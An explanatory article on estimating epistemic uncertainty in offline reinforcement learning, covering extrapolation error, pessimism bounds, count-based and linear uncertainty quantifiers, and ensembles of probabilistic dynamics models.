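# Epistemic uncertainty estimates learned from fixed datasets in reinforcement learning

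## Learning from a fixed dataset and why its gaps matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (a robot's joint angles and speeds, for example, or a patient's symptoms and test results) and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The state, action, reward and next state form a *transition*. The agent picks actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes total reward over time, with later rewards weighted less by a *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1.

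Ordinarily, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own transitions by trial and error, and every change to its policy leads to new experience. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent must learn the best policy it can from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without further contact with the environment. The policy that produced the recordings is the *behaviour policy*. It may have been a physician, a human driver, an older controller or some mixture of these, and often nobody can write it down. In the tutorial article *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of medicine, where hospitals hold long treatment histories but could not let a partly trained policy treat patients. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) add robotics, education and autonomous driving. They also distinguish offline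 from *off-policy* learning, in which the agent reuses old transitions but continues to collect new ones. Any off-policy algorithm can in theory run on a fixed dataset, but many fail in practice because their designers relied on new experience to correct mistakes.

An agent that only copied the actions in the dataset could do about as well as the behaviour policy. To do better, it must choose different actions in some states and estimate their outcomes, even though the dataset may rarely or never contain those actions.

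### How a value update reaches beyond the data

Many algorithms make this judgement through a *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the discounted future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the best possible policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available in s′, and the average is over the environment's randomness. Q-learning turns the equation into a training procedure in which a neural network estimates Q. For each recorded transition, the algorithm computes the bracket on the right from the network's own output and adjusts the network to move Q(s, a) towards this target. Using one estimate to build another is called *bootstrapping*.

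A recorded transition contains s, a, r and s′, but not the next action a′. Suppose that in the logs a warehouse robot turns left in state s, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in s′, where it only ever slows down. The network correctly estimates the value of slowing down as 5. Because a network produces an output for any input, it also estimates the value of accelerating, as 9, although the true value is 2. With γ = 0.99, the correct target for turning left is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. But the target is computed from the maximum estimate in s′, so it becomes 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91. On the next pass, the inflated value carries over into the target for every transition that leads into s.

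Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error* and traced it to three related causes. First, the dataset may have no data near (s′, a′). Second, if the environment is random and the samples are few, the recorded next states may not reflect the true probabilities. Third, even with enough data, training weights each transition by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the fit may be poor for the states and actions the new policy reaches.

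Errors of this kind can cause harm even when they average zero. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Jensen's inequality to show that when the individual estimates have random errors with mean zero, the expected maximum of the estimates is at least as large as the true maximum. For example, if ten actions have equal true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest estimate is on average about 1.54 too high. Maximisation therefore favours overestimated actions, most strongly where the errors are largest, which tends to be where data are missing. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that, when actions were continuous, those with the highest learned Q-value almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range,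 outside the region that the data covered. The recorded actions had an average size of around 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote down how the errors build up. Let eₖ be the distance between the estimate and the true optimal value after k rounds of updates, and δₖ the error that the network makes in fitting its current target. Then

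eₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of the average of eₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Each round passes on the previous round's error, slightly discounted, and adds its own. If δ were the same everywhere, the bound would settle at δ / (1 − γ), or a hundred times δ for γ = 0.99. That is a worst case, but training never directly reduces δ at state-action pairs missing from the dataset, so δ can be large there. In a small grid world, Kumar and colleagues saw errors spread from rarely visited squares into well-covered ones.

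An agent that keeps collecting experience can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, receiving less reward than predicted, and lowering its estimate. Overestimation can even be useful to such an agent because it leads the agent to explore. In offline training, the transition that would correct the estimate never enters the dataset, so the estimate stays high however long training continues.

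Fujimoto and colleagues showed this in experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a Q-network. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same transitions, but only one chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In a second experiment, an offline agent trained on a million transitions from an expert soon began choosing actions the expert would not take, and it failed to learn. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With expert data, the actual returns were negative while the learned Q-values were large and positive. Enlarging the dataset did not fix this, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause.

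Levine and colleagues note, however, that standard algorithms can do very well when the behaviour policy chose its actions uniformly at random, since no action is then missing from the data. Performance depends on which state-action pairs the dataset covers, and size alone does not determine that.

The effect of gaps in the data can be stated exactly when values are stored in a table instead of a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset then converges to the optimal values of a different environment. In that environment, transitions occur with the frequencies found in the data, and any state-action pair missing from the data ends the episode immediately with a reward equal to its initial table value, which is arbitrary and never updated. A neural network instead extrapolates the values of missing pairs from other inputs, which is harder to inspect.

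Gaps also matter when the finished policy runs in the real environment, because it may reach states that the behaviour policy never visited. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result for imitation, a simpler problem in which every state in the dataset is labelled with the optimal action. If the learned policy errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, the best general bound on its mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. If the learner can collect new labelled states along its own path, the bound grows with Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the two terms are 10 and 0.1.

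Levine and colleagues sort the remedies within Q-learning and related methods into two broad groups. One keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. The other estimates how uncertain each Q-value is and relies less on the uncertain ones, which in principle lets the agent depart from the behaviour policy wherever the data justify it. The success of this second approach depends on how good the uncertainty estimate is and whether it measures the right kind of uncertainty.

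### Ignorance and randomness

Suppose someone has tossed one coin a thousand times and counted 500 heads, while nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may be biased in either direction by any amount. The best forecast for the next toss of either coin is a 50% chance of heads. Nearly all the uncertainty about the first coin is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from the randomness of tossing, and further tosses will not remove it. But much of the uncertainty about the second comes from ignorance of the coin's bias. This kind is called *epistemic*, and further tosses will shrink it.

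If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose p is the coin's unknown chance of heads, and every value of p is equally plausible before the first toss. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of p. The total is 0.25 for both coins. For the untossed coin, the aleatoric part is about 0.167 and the epistemic part is about 0.083. For the coin tossed a thousand times, the epistemic part is about 0.00025, so nearly all the variance is aleatoric.

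An offline agent needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone. If a slippery floor sends a robot left or right at random, the agent can still learn the average outcome when the logs contain enough crossings. An agent that relied on total uncertainty would avoid noisy but well-recorded situations, and might rate a completely unfamiliar one as safe because the predicted noise there is small.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that additional information can reduce. They also concede that "reducible" is a blurry term, since adding a new feature to the description of each case can make apparently random outcomes predictable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about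 a coin toss. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the toss is random only relative to a model that omits the physics.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a problem where all training inputs come from one location, whose labels are fair coin flips, while the label at a second location equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from the first location carries any information about the bit, but a single observation at the second reveals it. The robot that never accelerates in s′ is in a similar position. Another million transitions from the same behaviour policy would leave the value of accelerating as unknown as before, but a few trials of accelerating could largely settle it. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore best understood as uncertainty that more data *of the right kind* would reduce, which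 the behaviour policy may be unable to supply.

### Counting visits

When states and actions are few, the simplest estimator of epistemic uncertainty is a count. Let N be the number of times that the dataset contains action a in state s, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of N independent rewards is likely to stray from the true mean:

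probability that the gap is at least w ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nw²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.1 and solving for w gives the half-width of a 90% confidence interval, w = √(ln 20 / 2N). After 4 samples w is about 0.61, so an observed average of 0.5 rules out no possible value of the true mean. After 400 samples, a hundred times as many, w is about 0.061, a tenth of its earlier value. With N = 0 the formula gives no finite bound, which is correct for an action that never appears in the data.

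The half-width can change which action an agent picks. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.9 over 4 samples and another has an average of 0.6 over 400. An agent that compares only the averages picks the first. An agent that subtracts the half-width from each average before comparing gets about 0.29 and 0.54, so it picks the second. Lowering an action's estimated value according to its uncertainty is called *pessimism*.

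Even in this simple case, the interval's guarantee is limited. It holds for one state-action pair at a time. For a 90% guarantee over 1,000 pairs at once, the half-width at 400 samples per pair rises to about 0.11. The interval also covers only the immediate reward. With γ = 0.99, discounted totals can range from 0 to 100, and 400 independent samples of such a total would give a half-width of about 6.1. The formula also ignores how much the rewards vary, so noisy rewards don't widen the interval, but it is wider than necessary where every sample is the same.

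### When no state repeats

Counts are little use when states are continuous. Two recordings of a robot's joint angles will almost never match to the last decimal, so nearly every state-action pair in the dataset has a count of one, and every pair outside it has a count of zero. Dividing each dimension into bins helps only when there are few dimensions. HalfCheetah has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, so ten bins for each make 10²³ cells, while the dataset has perhaps a million transitions. Counts are even less useful for camera images, because a change in the lighting alters every pixel even when the situation is the same.

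Researchers first met this problem in exploration, where an agent seeks out rarely visited states instead of avoiding them. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with a *pseudo-count* that generalises across similar states. It uses a model that assigns each state a probability, ρ, which becomes ρ′ after the model sees that state once more. If the state had occurred N times in n observations, these probabilities would be ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count, ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), which is meaningful even for a state that has never occurred exactly. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a more direct method for robots with fewer than 100 state dimensions. Each recorded state-action pair adds 1 to the count of an identical pair and a smaller amount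 to the counts of its neighbours.

Both methods need a measure of similarity, which is hard to choose. If the kernel (the function that sets how much each neighbour contributes) is too wide, unexplored regions look familiar, and if it is too narrow, the original problem returns. For images, distance between pixels is a poor guide to whether two scenes will develop alike. The density-based method also has awkward technical requirements, such as updating the model exactly once per visit, which rules out ordinary training in batches (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023, *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*). So in large problems the estimator has to learn from the data which differences between situations matter, usually with a neural network.

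A single network trained to predict outcomes does not indicate when it is extrapolating. The most common remedy is to train an *ensemble* of several networks for the same task, usually from different random starting weights and sometimes on different resamples of the dataset. Training makes their predictions similar where data are plentiful, but nothing in the training objective makes them agree where data are missing, so their random differences can persist there. The spread of their predictions, called *ensemble disagreement*, is used as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The members may be Q-functions or *dynamics models*, which predict the next state and often the reward. Levine and colleagues write that the method is expected to give substantially larger uncertainty for actions outside the data. This is not guaranteed, because networks with the same architecture and training procedure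 can also agree on a wrong answer.

The designer of an epistemic uncertainty estimator first has to decide what it should measure uncertainty about, because uncertainty about the next state can differ from uncertainty about long-run value. The designer then trains several networks that vary enough for their disagreement to be informative. The resulting estimate can be used to penalize value or reward, or to bound the region in which the agent may act. Setting a boundary requires an uncertainty threshold. The state-action pairs at or below it form a *sublevel set*, whose meaning depends on how the threshold was chosen. Testing the estimator is the hardest part, because its estimates matter most where the dataset contains nothing to check them against.

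## What the uncertainty estimate should measure

An estimator of epistemic uncertainty can have one of three targets. The first is the error of a dynamics model, or how far the predicted next state and reward are from the true ones. The second is the error of a value function, or how far Q(s, a) is from the discounted reward the agent would actually collect. The third is how far a state-action pair is from the recorded pairs, or how sparse the recorded pairs are around it, which can be measured without predicting any outcome. All three tend to be large where data are missing, so they are easy to confuse.

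*Model error* suits an agent that plans or trains inside a learned dynamics model. A designer can measure it directly by comparing the model's predictions with recorded next states held out of training. An estimate of next-state error also remains usable when the task changes, because it does not depend on the reward. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced an algorithm that penalizes reward by an estimate of the model's error, explains that an agent may need to go outside the states and actions in the data because the recorded behaviour is usually suboptimal or because the task has changed.

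*Value error* is closer to what matters when an agent chooses between actions. A model may misplace a distant cart by a metre without affecting the value of any action available to the robot, while a one-centimetre error beside a ledge may determine whether the robot falls. But value error is harder to check, because each transition contains only one reward and a value depends on all later rewards under a policy that nobody may ever have run.

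*Distance from the data* requires no outcomes at all. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, used a smoothed distance to the nearest recorded points. They proved that it equals, up to scaling and a constant, the negative logarithm of the data's density after blurring with Gaussian noise, so distance and density amount to the same target. It suits planners that improve a plan by following gradients, since reducing the distance leads the plan back to recorded data. To say anything about error, however, it needs a further assumption. If the model's error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

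error at x ≤ error at the nearest recorded point + L · (distance to that point)

With L = 2, an error of 0.05 at the nearest point and a distance of 0.1, the error is at most 0.25. L is usually unknown. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating it from the slopes between pairs of recorded points, but this may miss a sudden jump where there are no recordings. Plain distance also ignores noise, because it is zero for a pair recorded only once, even if one sample gives a poor estimate of the average outcome.

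### How the targets come apart

A model can be accurate far from its training data. For example, a model trained on robot logs with speeds only up to 1 metre per second may still predict well at 3 metres per second if it has learned that position changes by speed times time. Value functions can generalize too. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that deep Q-functions approximate well inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. This region can include wide gaps between data points that a strict density threshold would rule out.

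A model can also be wrong near the data, or even at recorded pairs. A ball that hits the edge of a post may go left or right depending on a tiny difference in angle. A network trained to minimize squared error tends to average the two outcomes and predict that the ball goes straight through the post. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such discontinuities can make next-state predictions highly uncertain even for pairs that resemble the data. They also warn that disagreement about the next state can be a poor indicator of overestimated value.

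*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest separation of model error from value error. Many offline algorithms train a Q-function on short rollouts in a learned model, starting from recorded states, and penalize uncertainty about the dynamics. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. This eliminated model error, and with it every such penalty, but the algorithms still failed on most of the benchmark environments.

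The Q-values exploded because of the length of the rollouts. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a rollout, so they appear in the training data as next states but never as states where the agent acts. Training uses their values in targets but never corrects them, and maximization selects the overestimated ones, just as it does with actions missing from a recorded dataset. Model error could have explained the exploding Q-values only if the rewards in the rollouts had been around 10⁸, but they stayed below 10. In a simple test environment, correcting only the values of the states reached on the last step fixed the problem.

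### Why the estimate should be an upper bound

A value estimate can be right on average and still lead to a poor choice of policy. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, illustrate this with 1,000 actions whose rewards are either 0 or 1. The first action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the dataset. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has a single trial. A poor action that succeeds on its only trial has an average of 1, and the chance that at least one of the 999 does so is about 99.996%. The first action almost certainly has an average slightly below 1, so an agent that compares averages nearly always picks a poor action.

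Subtracting the Hoeffding half-width from each average again reverses the choice. When the half-width is set so that the lower bounds for all 1,000 actions hold together with at least 90% probability, the first action's bound is about 0.97 and the others are all zero or below.

Buckman and colleagues trace the problem to an asymmetry. Underestimating a bad policy does no harm, and underestimating a good one matters little if another good policy remains. But a single large overestimate can be enough to make the agent choose badly. For a policy π, let gap(π) be how much less it earns than the best policy, and let μ(π) be a high-probability limit on the error in its estimated value. Their bounds on the shortfall of the chosen policy are

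without pessimism: min over π of [ gap(π) + μ(π) ] + max over π of μ(π)

with full pessimism: min over π of [ gap(π) + 2μ(π) ]

Suppose the data cover one good policy well, and that policy has a gap of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while another policy has an uncertainty of 50. The bound is 51.5 without pessimism and 2 with it. With pessimism, the agent needs data about only one good policy to get a small bound, rather than data about every policy.

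The penalty must also vary between choices, since subtracting the same amount from every policy leaves their ranking unchanged. Buckman and colleagues show that simply penalising the agent for departing from the behaviour policy is equivalent to assigning the largest possible uncertainty, 1/(1 − γ), to every state-action pair, however much data covers that pair. The penalty therefore does not shrink as data accumulate, and even an unlimited dataset does not guarantee the best policy. Their experiments in an 8-by-8 grid world, with up to 200,000 transitions, were consistent with this.

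*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Bayesian and optimistic methods alongside conservative ones as possible responses to uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) contrasts optimizing for the worst plausible model with keeping a probability distribution over models. A Bayesian agent that keeps such a distribution needs a realistic spread of models rather than an upper bound on error, but where data are missing, that spread depends on the designer's prior assumptions.

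### The uncertainty-quantifier condition

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, state exactly what a pessimistic agent needs. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. The *Bellman backup* of a state-action pair is its average reward plus the average estimated value of the next state. The true backup uses the environment's real probabilities, and the algorithm has to estimate it from data. A function Γ is a *ξ-uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the collection of the dataset,

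| estimated backup − true backup | ≤ Γ(s, a) for every state-action pair at every step

The condition concerns the error that one step adds. Both backups use the algorithm's own current value estimates, so those estimates need not be correct. A model error counts only to the extent that it changes the estimated value, so the centimetre error beside the ledge counts but the misplaced cart does not. The condition also covers errors in fitting the value function. In the experiment with true dynamics, a penalty for dynamics error alone does not satisfy the condition, because the Q-values of the last-step states were never fitted to any backup.

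Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it subtracts Γ from the estimated backup, limits the result to the possible range of returns, and picks the action with the highest result. Since the estimate was at most Γ too high or too low, the reduced value lies between 0 and 2Γ below the true backup. The chosen policy therefore earns at least its pessimistic estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the one for the best policy, which falls short of the truth by at most 2Γ per step. It follows that

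shortfall ≤ 2 · (sum over the H steps of the average Γ along the best policy's path)

*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the discounted version, in which the term for step t carries a weight of γᵗ.

The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy's path. If H = 10 and Γ is 0.05 at every step of that path, the shortfall is at most 1 out of a possible return of 10. If Γ is 5 at just one of those steps, the bound rises to 10.9, which exceeds the possible return and so guarantees nothing. Uncertainty away from the path does not affect the bound, so the behaviour policy may be poor as long as it sometimes took the best policy's actions in the states along the path, even if it did so in different episodes. But the designer does not know the best policy, and so cannot compute the bound from the dataset to check whether coverage is adequate.

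A quantifier must also be small to be useful. Setting Γ = H everywhere satisfies the condition but gives the agent no basis for choosing between actions.

### The linear case

Jin and colleagues construct a useful quantifier for environments with a linear structure. Each state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its *feature vector* φ, and the true backup is always φᵀw for some unknown weight vector w. The recorded transition i supplies a target yᵢ, its reward plus the estimated value of its next state, which equals φᵢᵀw plus noise εᵢ. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights, gives

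ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, where Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

Substituting φᵢᵀw + εᵢ for yᵢ gives ŵ − w = Λ⁻¹z, where z = Σ φᵢεᵢ − λw. The prediction error at any φ is therefore φᵀΛ⁻¹z, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits it into two factors:

| φᵀΛ⁻¹z | ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z)

The factor containing z is one number for the whole dataset and does not depend on where the agent makes its prediction. If β is a high-probability upper limit on that number, then

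Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

bounds the error everywhere at once. Researchers call this quantity a *bonus*, because exploring agents add it to the value where pessimistic agents subtract it. If each state-action pair has a feature of its own, it reduces to β/√(N + λ), where N is the number of visits, so it generalizes the count-based interval.

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the dataset contains 99 samples at (1, 0) and none along the second axis. Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1.

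| Point | φᵀΛ⁻¹φ | Bonus | Distance to nearest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/100 | 0.1β | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1/1 | 1.0β | 1.4 |
| (10, 0) | 100/100 | 1.0β | 9 |

The points (0, 1) and (10, 0) have the same bonus, although (10, 0) is more than six times as far from the data. If the relation is linear, samples at (1, 0) also provide information about (10, 0), though any error in the slope is multiplied by ten there. They provide no information about the second axis. Jin and colleagues' theorem assumes feature vectors no longer than 1, so it does not cover (10, 0), but the inequality still holds there if the linear relation extends that far.

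Without that condition, the bonus can shrink while the error stays large. Suppose the 99 targets average 1 and the true backup levels off at 1 beyond the recorded point. Ridge regression gives a slope of 0.99 and predicts 9.9 at (10, 0), which is 8.9 too high. With 9,999 samples at the same place, the bonus at (10, 0) falls from 1.0β to 0.1β, but the prediction is still about 9 too high. The matrix Λ contains only the features of the recorded pairs, not their outcomes, so even a very poor fit would not enlarge the square-root factor.

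The size of β is also a practical problem. Jin and colleagues set it to c · dH · √log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded episodes and c is an unspecified constant. For d = 2, H = 10, K = 99 and ξ = 0.1, this is about 65c, while no return can exceed 10. Buckman and colleagues absorbed such constants into a single coefficient, which they chose by hand for their grid world. They acknowledge that tuning it requires trying policies in the environment, which is not allowed in the offline setting.

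### What deep networks lose

The linear proof assumes fixed features and a correct linear relation. Jin and colleagues extend it to kernel methods, which replace the explicit list of features with a similarity function, but they must assume that every backup belongs to a limited class of functions set by the kernel. A deep network's features change during training. An update at one state-action pair also shifts the network's output at others, so the number of samples at a pair no longer determines the error there. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to compute a valid bound on the backup error for neural networks, and that ensembles lacked a sound theoretical basis for this purpose.

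Recent work supports using such estimates, but on empirical grounds. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says that prediction error outside the data is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty, and that inaccurate estimates often make the learned policy worse. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that neural networks are known to be overconfident on unfamiliar state-action pairs, and that ensembles and Bayesian methods only partly correct this.

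Correlation with the true error is a much weaker condition than the one in the theorem. If an estimate equals one tenth of the true error everywhere, the correlation is perfect, yet the estimate is too low wherever the error is nonzero. Multiplying the estimate by ten would fix this, but the designer can learn that factor only from measured errors, and the right factor may differ where no errors have been measured. With deep networks, Γ is therefore a heuristic, and the designer has to test whether it is large enough at the state-action pairs the policy will visit.

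## Training an ensemble of dynamics models

The usual way to estimate the error of a learned dynamics model is to train a *probabilistic ensemble*, in which each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward instead of a single value. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method for ordinary prediction problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to dynamics models for agents that collect their own data. Training works the same way on a fixed dataset, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) calls probabilistic ensembles the canonical approach for offline agents that use a dynamics model.

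### Preparing the data

The designer first sets aside part of the dataset, often a tenth, to test the networks on transitions they did not train on. Consecutive transitions are nearly identical, so splitting them at random would put near copies of the training data in the held-out set and make the networks look more accurate than they are. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026), which models simulated four-legged robots, avoids this by assigning each whole trajectory to either the training set or the held-out set. Even then, the held-out transitions come from the same behaviour policy, so a low held-out error does not show that the networks are accurate for actions that policy never took.

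Next, the designer rescales every dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using statistics from the training split only. Otherwise a joint speed in degrees per second would far outweigh a position in metres in any later measure of distance between predictions. The networks usually predict the change in state rather than the next state. Chua and colleagues also replace each input angle with its sine and cosine, so that 359° and 1° are close together.

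### Predicting a mean and a variance

For each quantity, a network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². If y is the recorded outcome, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution, which up to a constant is

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Increasing σ² reduces the penalty for errors but increases the logarithmic term. For a given average squared error, the loss is smallest when σ² equals that error. If a network's predictions have a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in situations the dataset covers well, it therefore learns a variance of about 0.01 there, without noise labels.

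The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but it also includes any error that the network fails to remove. If the ball that hits the edge of a post ends up at −1 or +1 equally often, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, so it is centred on an outcome that never occurs. Chua and colleagues note that a Gaussian is reasonable only if the distribution of outcomes has a single peak.

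The loss does not constrain σ² away from the recorded pairs. Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally fell to zero or grew extremely large at unfamiliar states. They added soft upper and lower limits to the predicted variance, with a small penalty that keeps those limits near the extremes seen in training. This helped considerably, but a network can still output any value between the limits.

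A simpler design trains each network to predict a mean but no variance, as *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization* (2019) did. The spread of the networks' predictions is then the only measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this spread measured predictive uncertainty less well than a learned variance did on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. But they compared measures of total uncertainty, and an offline agent needs the epistemic part, so their result does not rule out the simpler design.

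### Making the members differ

Networks trained with the same architecture, starting weights, data and sample order would be identical, so their disagreement would be zero everywhere. Designers therefore give each member different random starting weights and shuffle its training data differently. Some also train each member on a *bootstrap sample*, N transitions drawn with replacement from the N in the training set.

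A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, and how much resampling affects disagreement depends on how often a situation was recorded. If the dataset contains a situation once, there is a 90% chance that at least one of five members trains without it, so the members may well differ there. If it appears ten times, the chance that a given member misses all ten is about 1 in 22,000. If it never appears, resampling can create disagreement there only indirectly, by changing how the members fit the data elsewhere.

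Chua and colleagues used the bootstrap, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made performance worse and that random starting weights and shuffling the data were enough. They point out that neural networks usually do better with more data, and each bootstrapped member misses over a third of the distinct samples.

To investigate why random starting weights work so well in ensembles, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers and counted how often pairs of them assigned different labels to the same image. Networks with different starting weights disagreed much more than snapshots saved during a single training run, so saving several snapshots of one run is a poor substitute for an ensemble. The separately initialized networks also combined accuracy and diversity better than networks sampled from around one trained solution, for instance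 by randomly switching off some of its units.

Starting ensemble members from copies of a partly trained network may have a similar drawback. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that, after some point early in training, runs that differ only in data order and augmentation end up in connected solutions, meaning that averaging the weights of two such networks does not greatly increase the loss. Copies made after that point may therefore explore fewer alternatives than networks trained separately from the start. All this evidence comes from classifiers, so it does not settle how dynamics models extrapolate.

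Separate networks also take a lot of compute. An ensemble can use less by sharing a *trunk*, which processes the input once and feeds several small output networks, or *heads*. Zymla and colleagues put five heads on a recurrent trunk, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and trained each head on its own bootstrap sample during a warm-up phase. Leaving out the bootstrap made little difference to the final prediction error, but this comparison did not test the uncertainty estimate.

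When ensemble members share a trunk, their heads can disagree only about information that the trunk passes on. If the trunk gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, every head makes the same prediction it makes for the familiar input, and disagreement stays as low as it is on the training data. With separate networks, disagreement would stay this low only if every member made such a mistake independently. How much disagreement a shared trunk loses in practice has to be measured.

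### Choosing the number of members

Ensembles commonly have five members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend this size, and Chua and colleagues found it sufficient in all their experiments. MBPO, an algorithm that trains an agent on short rollouts in a learned model, uses seven networks and keeps the five with the lowest held-out error, known as *elites*. Lu and colleagues found no published justification for these numbers. They ran an automatic search over sizes from 1 to 15 for each of twelve benchmark datasets, and the selected sizes ranged from 6 to 13. The search tuned other settings at the same time, so these results don't show the effect of ensemble size alone. In separate tests, extra members improved the uncertainty estimate in some settings and worsened it in others.

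Using more than five members gives a more reliable estimate of how much their predictions vary. If the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, a standard deviation computed from five of them would typically be off by about a third, and one computed from ten by about a quarter. The largest difference between any two members also grows with ensemble size, averaging 2.3 standard deviations for five draws and 3.1 for ten, so a threshold tuned with five members would be too strict with ten. Lu and colleagues saw this kind of instability in measures that take a maximum over members, while the ensemble standard deviation changed least.

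Held-out error also determines when training stops. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, but stops early if the held-out error rises 10% above its lowest value. According to Lu and colleagues, the code for *MOPO* trains the networks on likelihood but validates them on squared error, which checks the predicted means and ignores the predicted variances. The code simulates transitions with the five elites but computes its penalty from all seven networks. This is sensible because a slightly less accurate network may still add useful disagreement where data are missing.

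### Measuring disagreement

At a given state-action pair, member i predicts a Gaussian pᵢ with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, or variance σᵢ² for a single quantity. If the K members have equal weight, the law of total variance splits the variance of the combined prediction into two parts:

total variance = (1/K) Σ σᵢ² + (1/K) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Here μ̄ is the average of the means. The average of the σᵢ² is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. This is the same split as in the two-coin example, with networks in place of the possible biases.

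Lu and colleagues collected most of the measures in the table below from earlier algorithms. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the table's Jensen-Rényi divergence in a robot safety filter.

| Measure | Formula | Uncertainty it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | max over i of ‖Σᵢ‖ | Aleatoric, by design |
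| Largest pairwise difference | max over i, j of ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | Epistemic |
| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the total variance | Both |
| Log-likelihood variance | variance over i of log pᵢ(s′), with s′ sampled from one member | Both |
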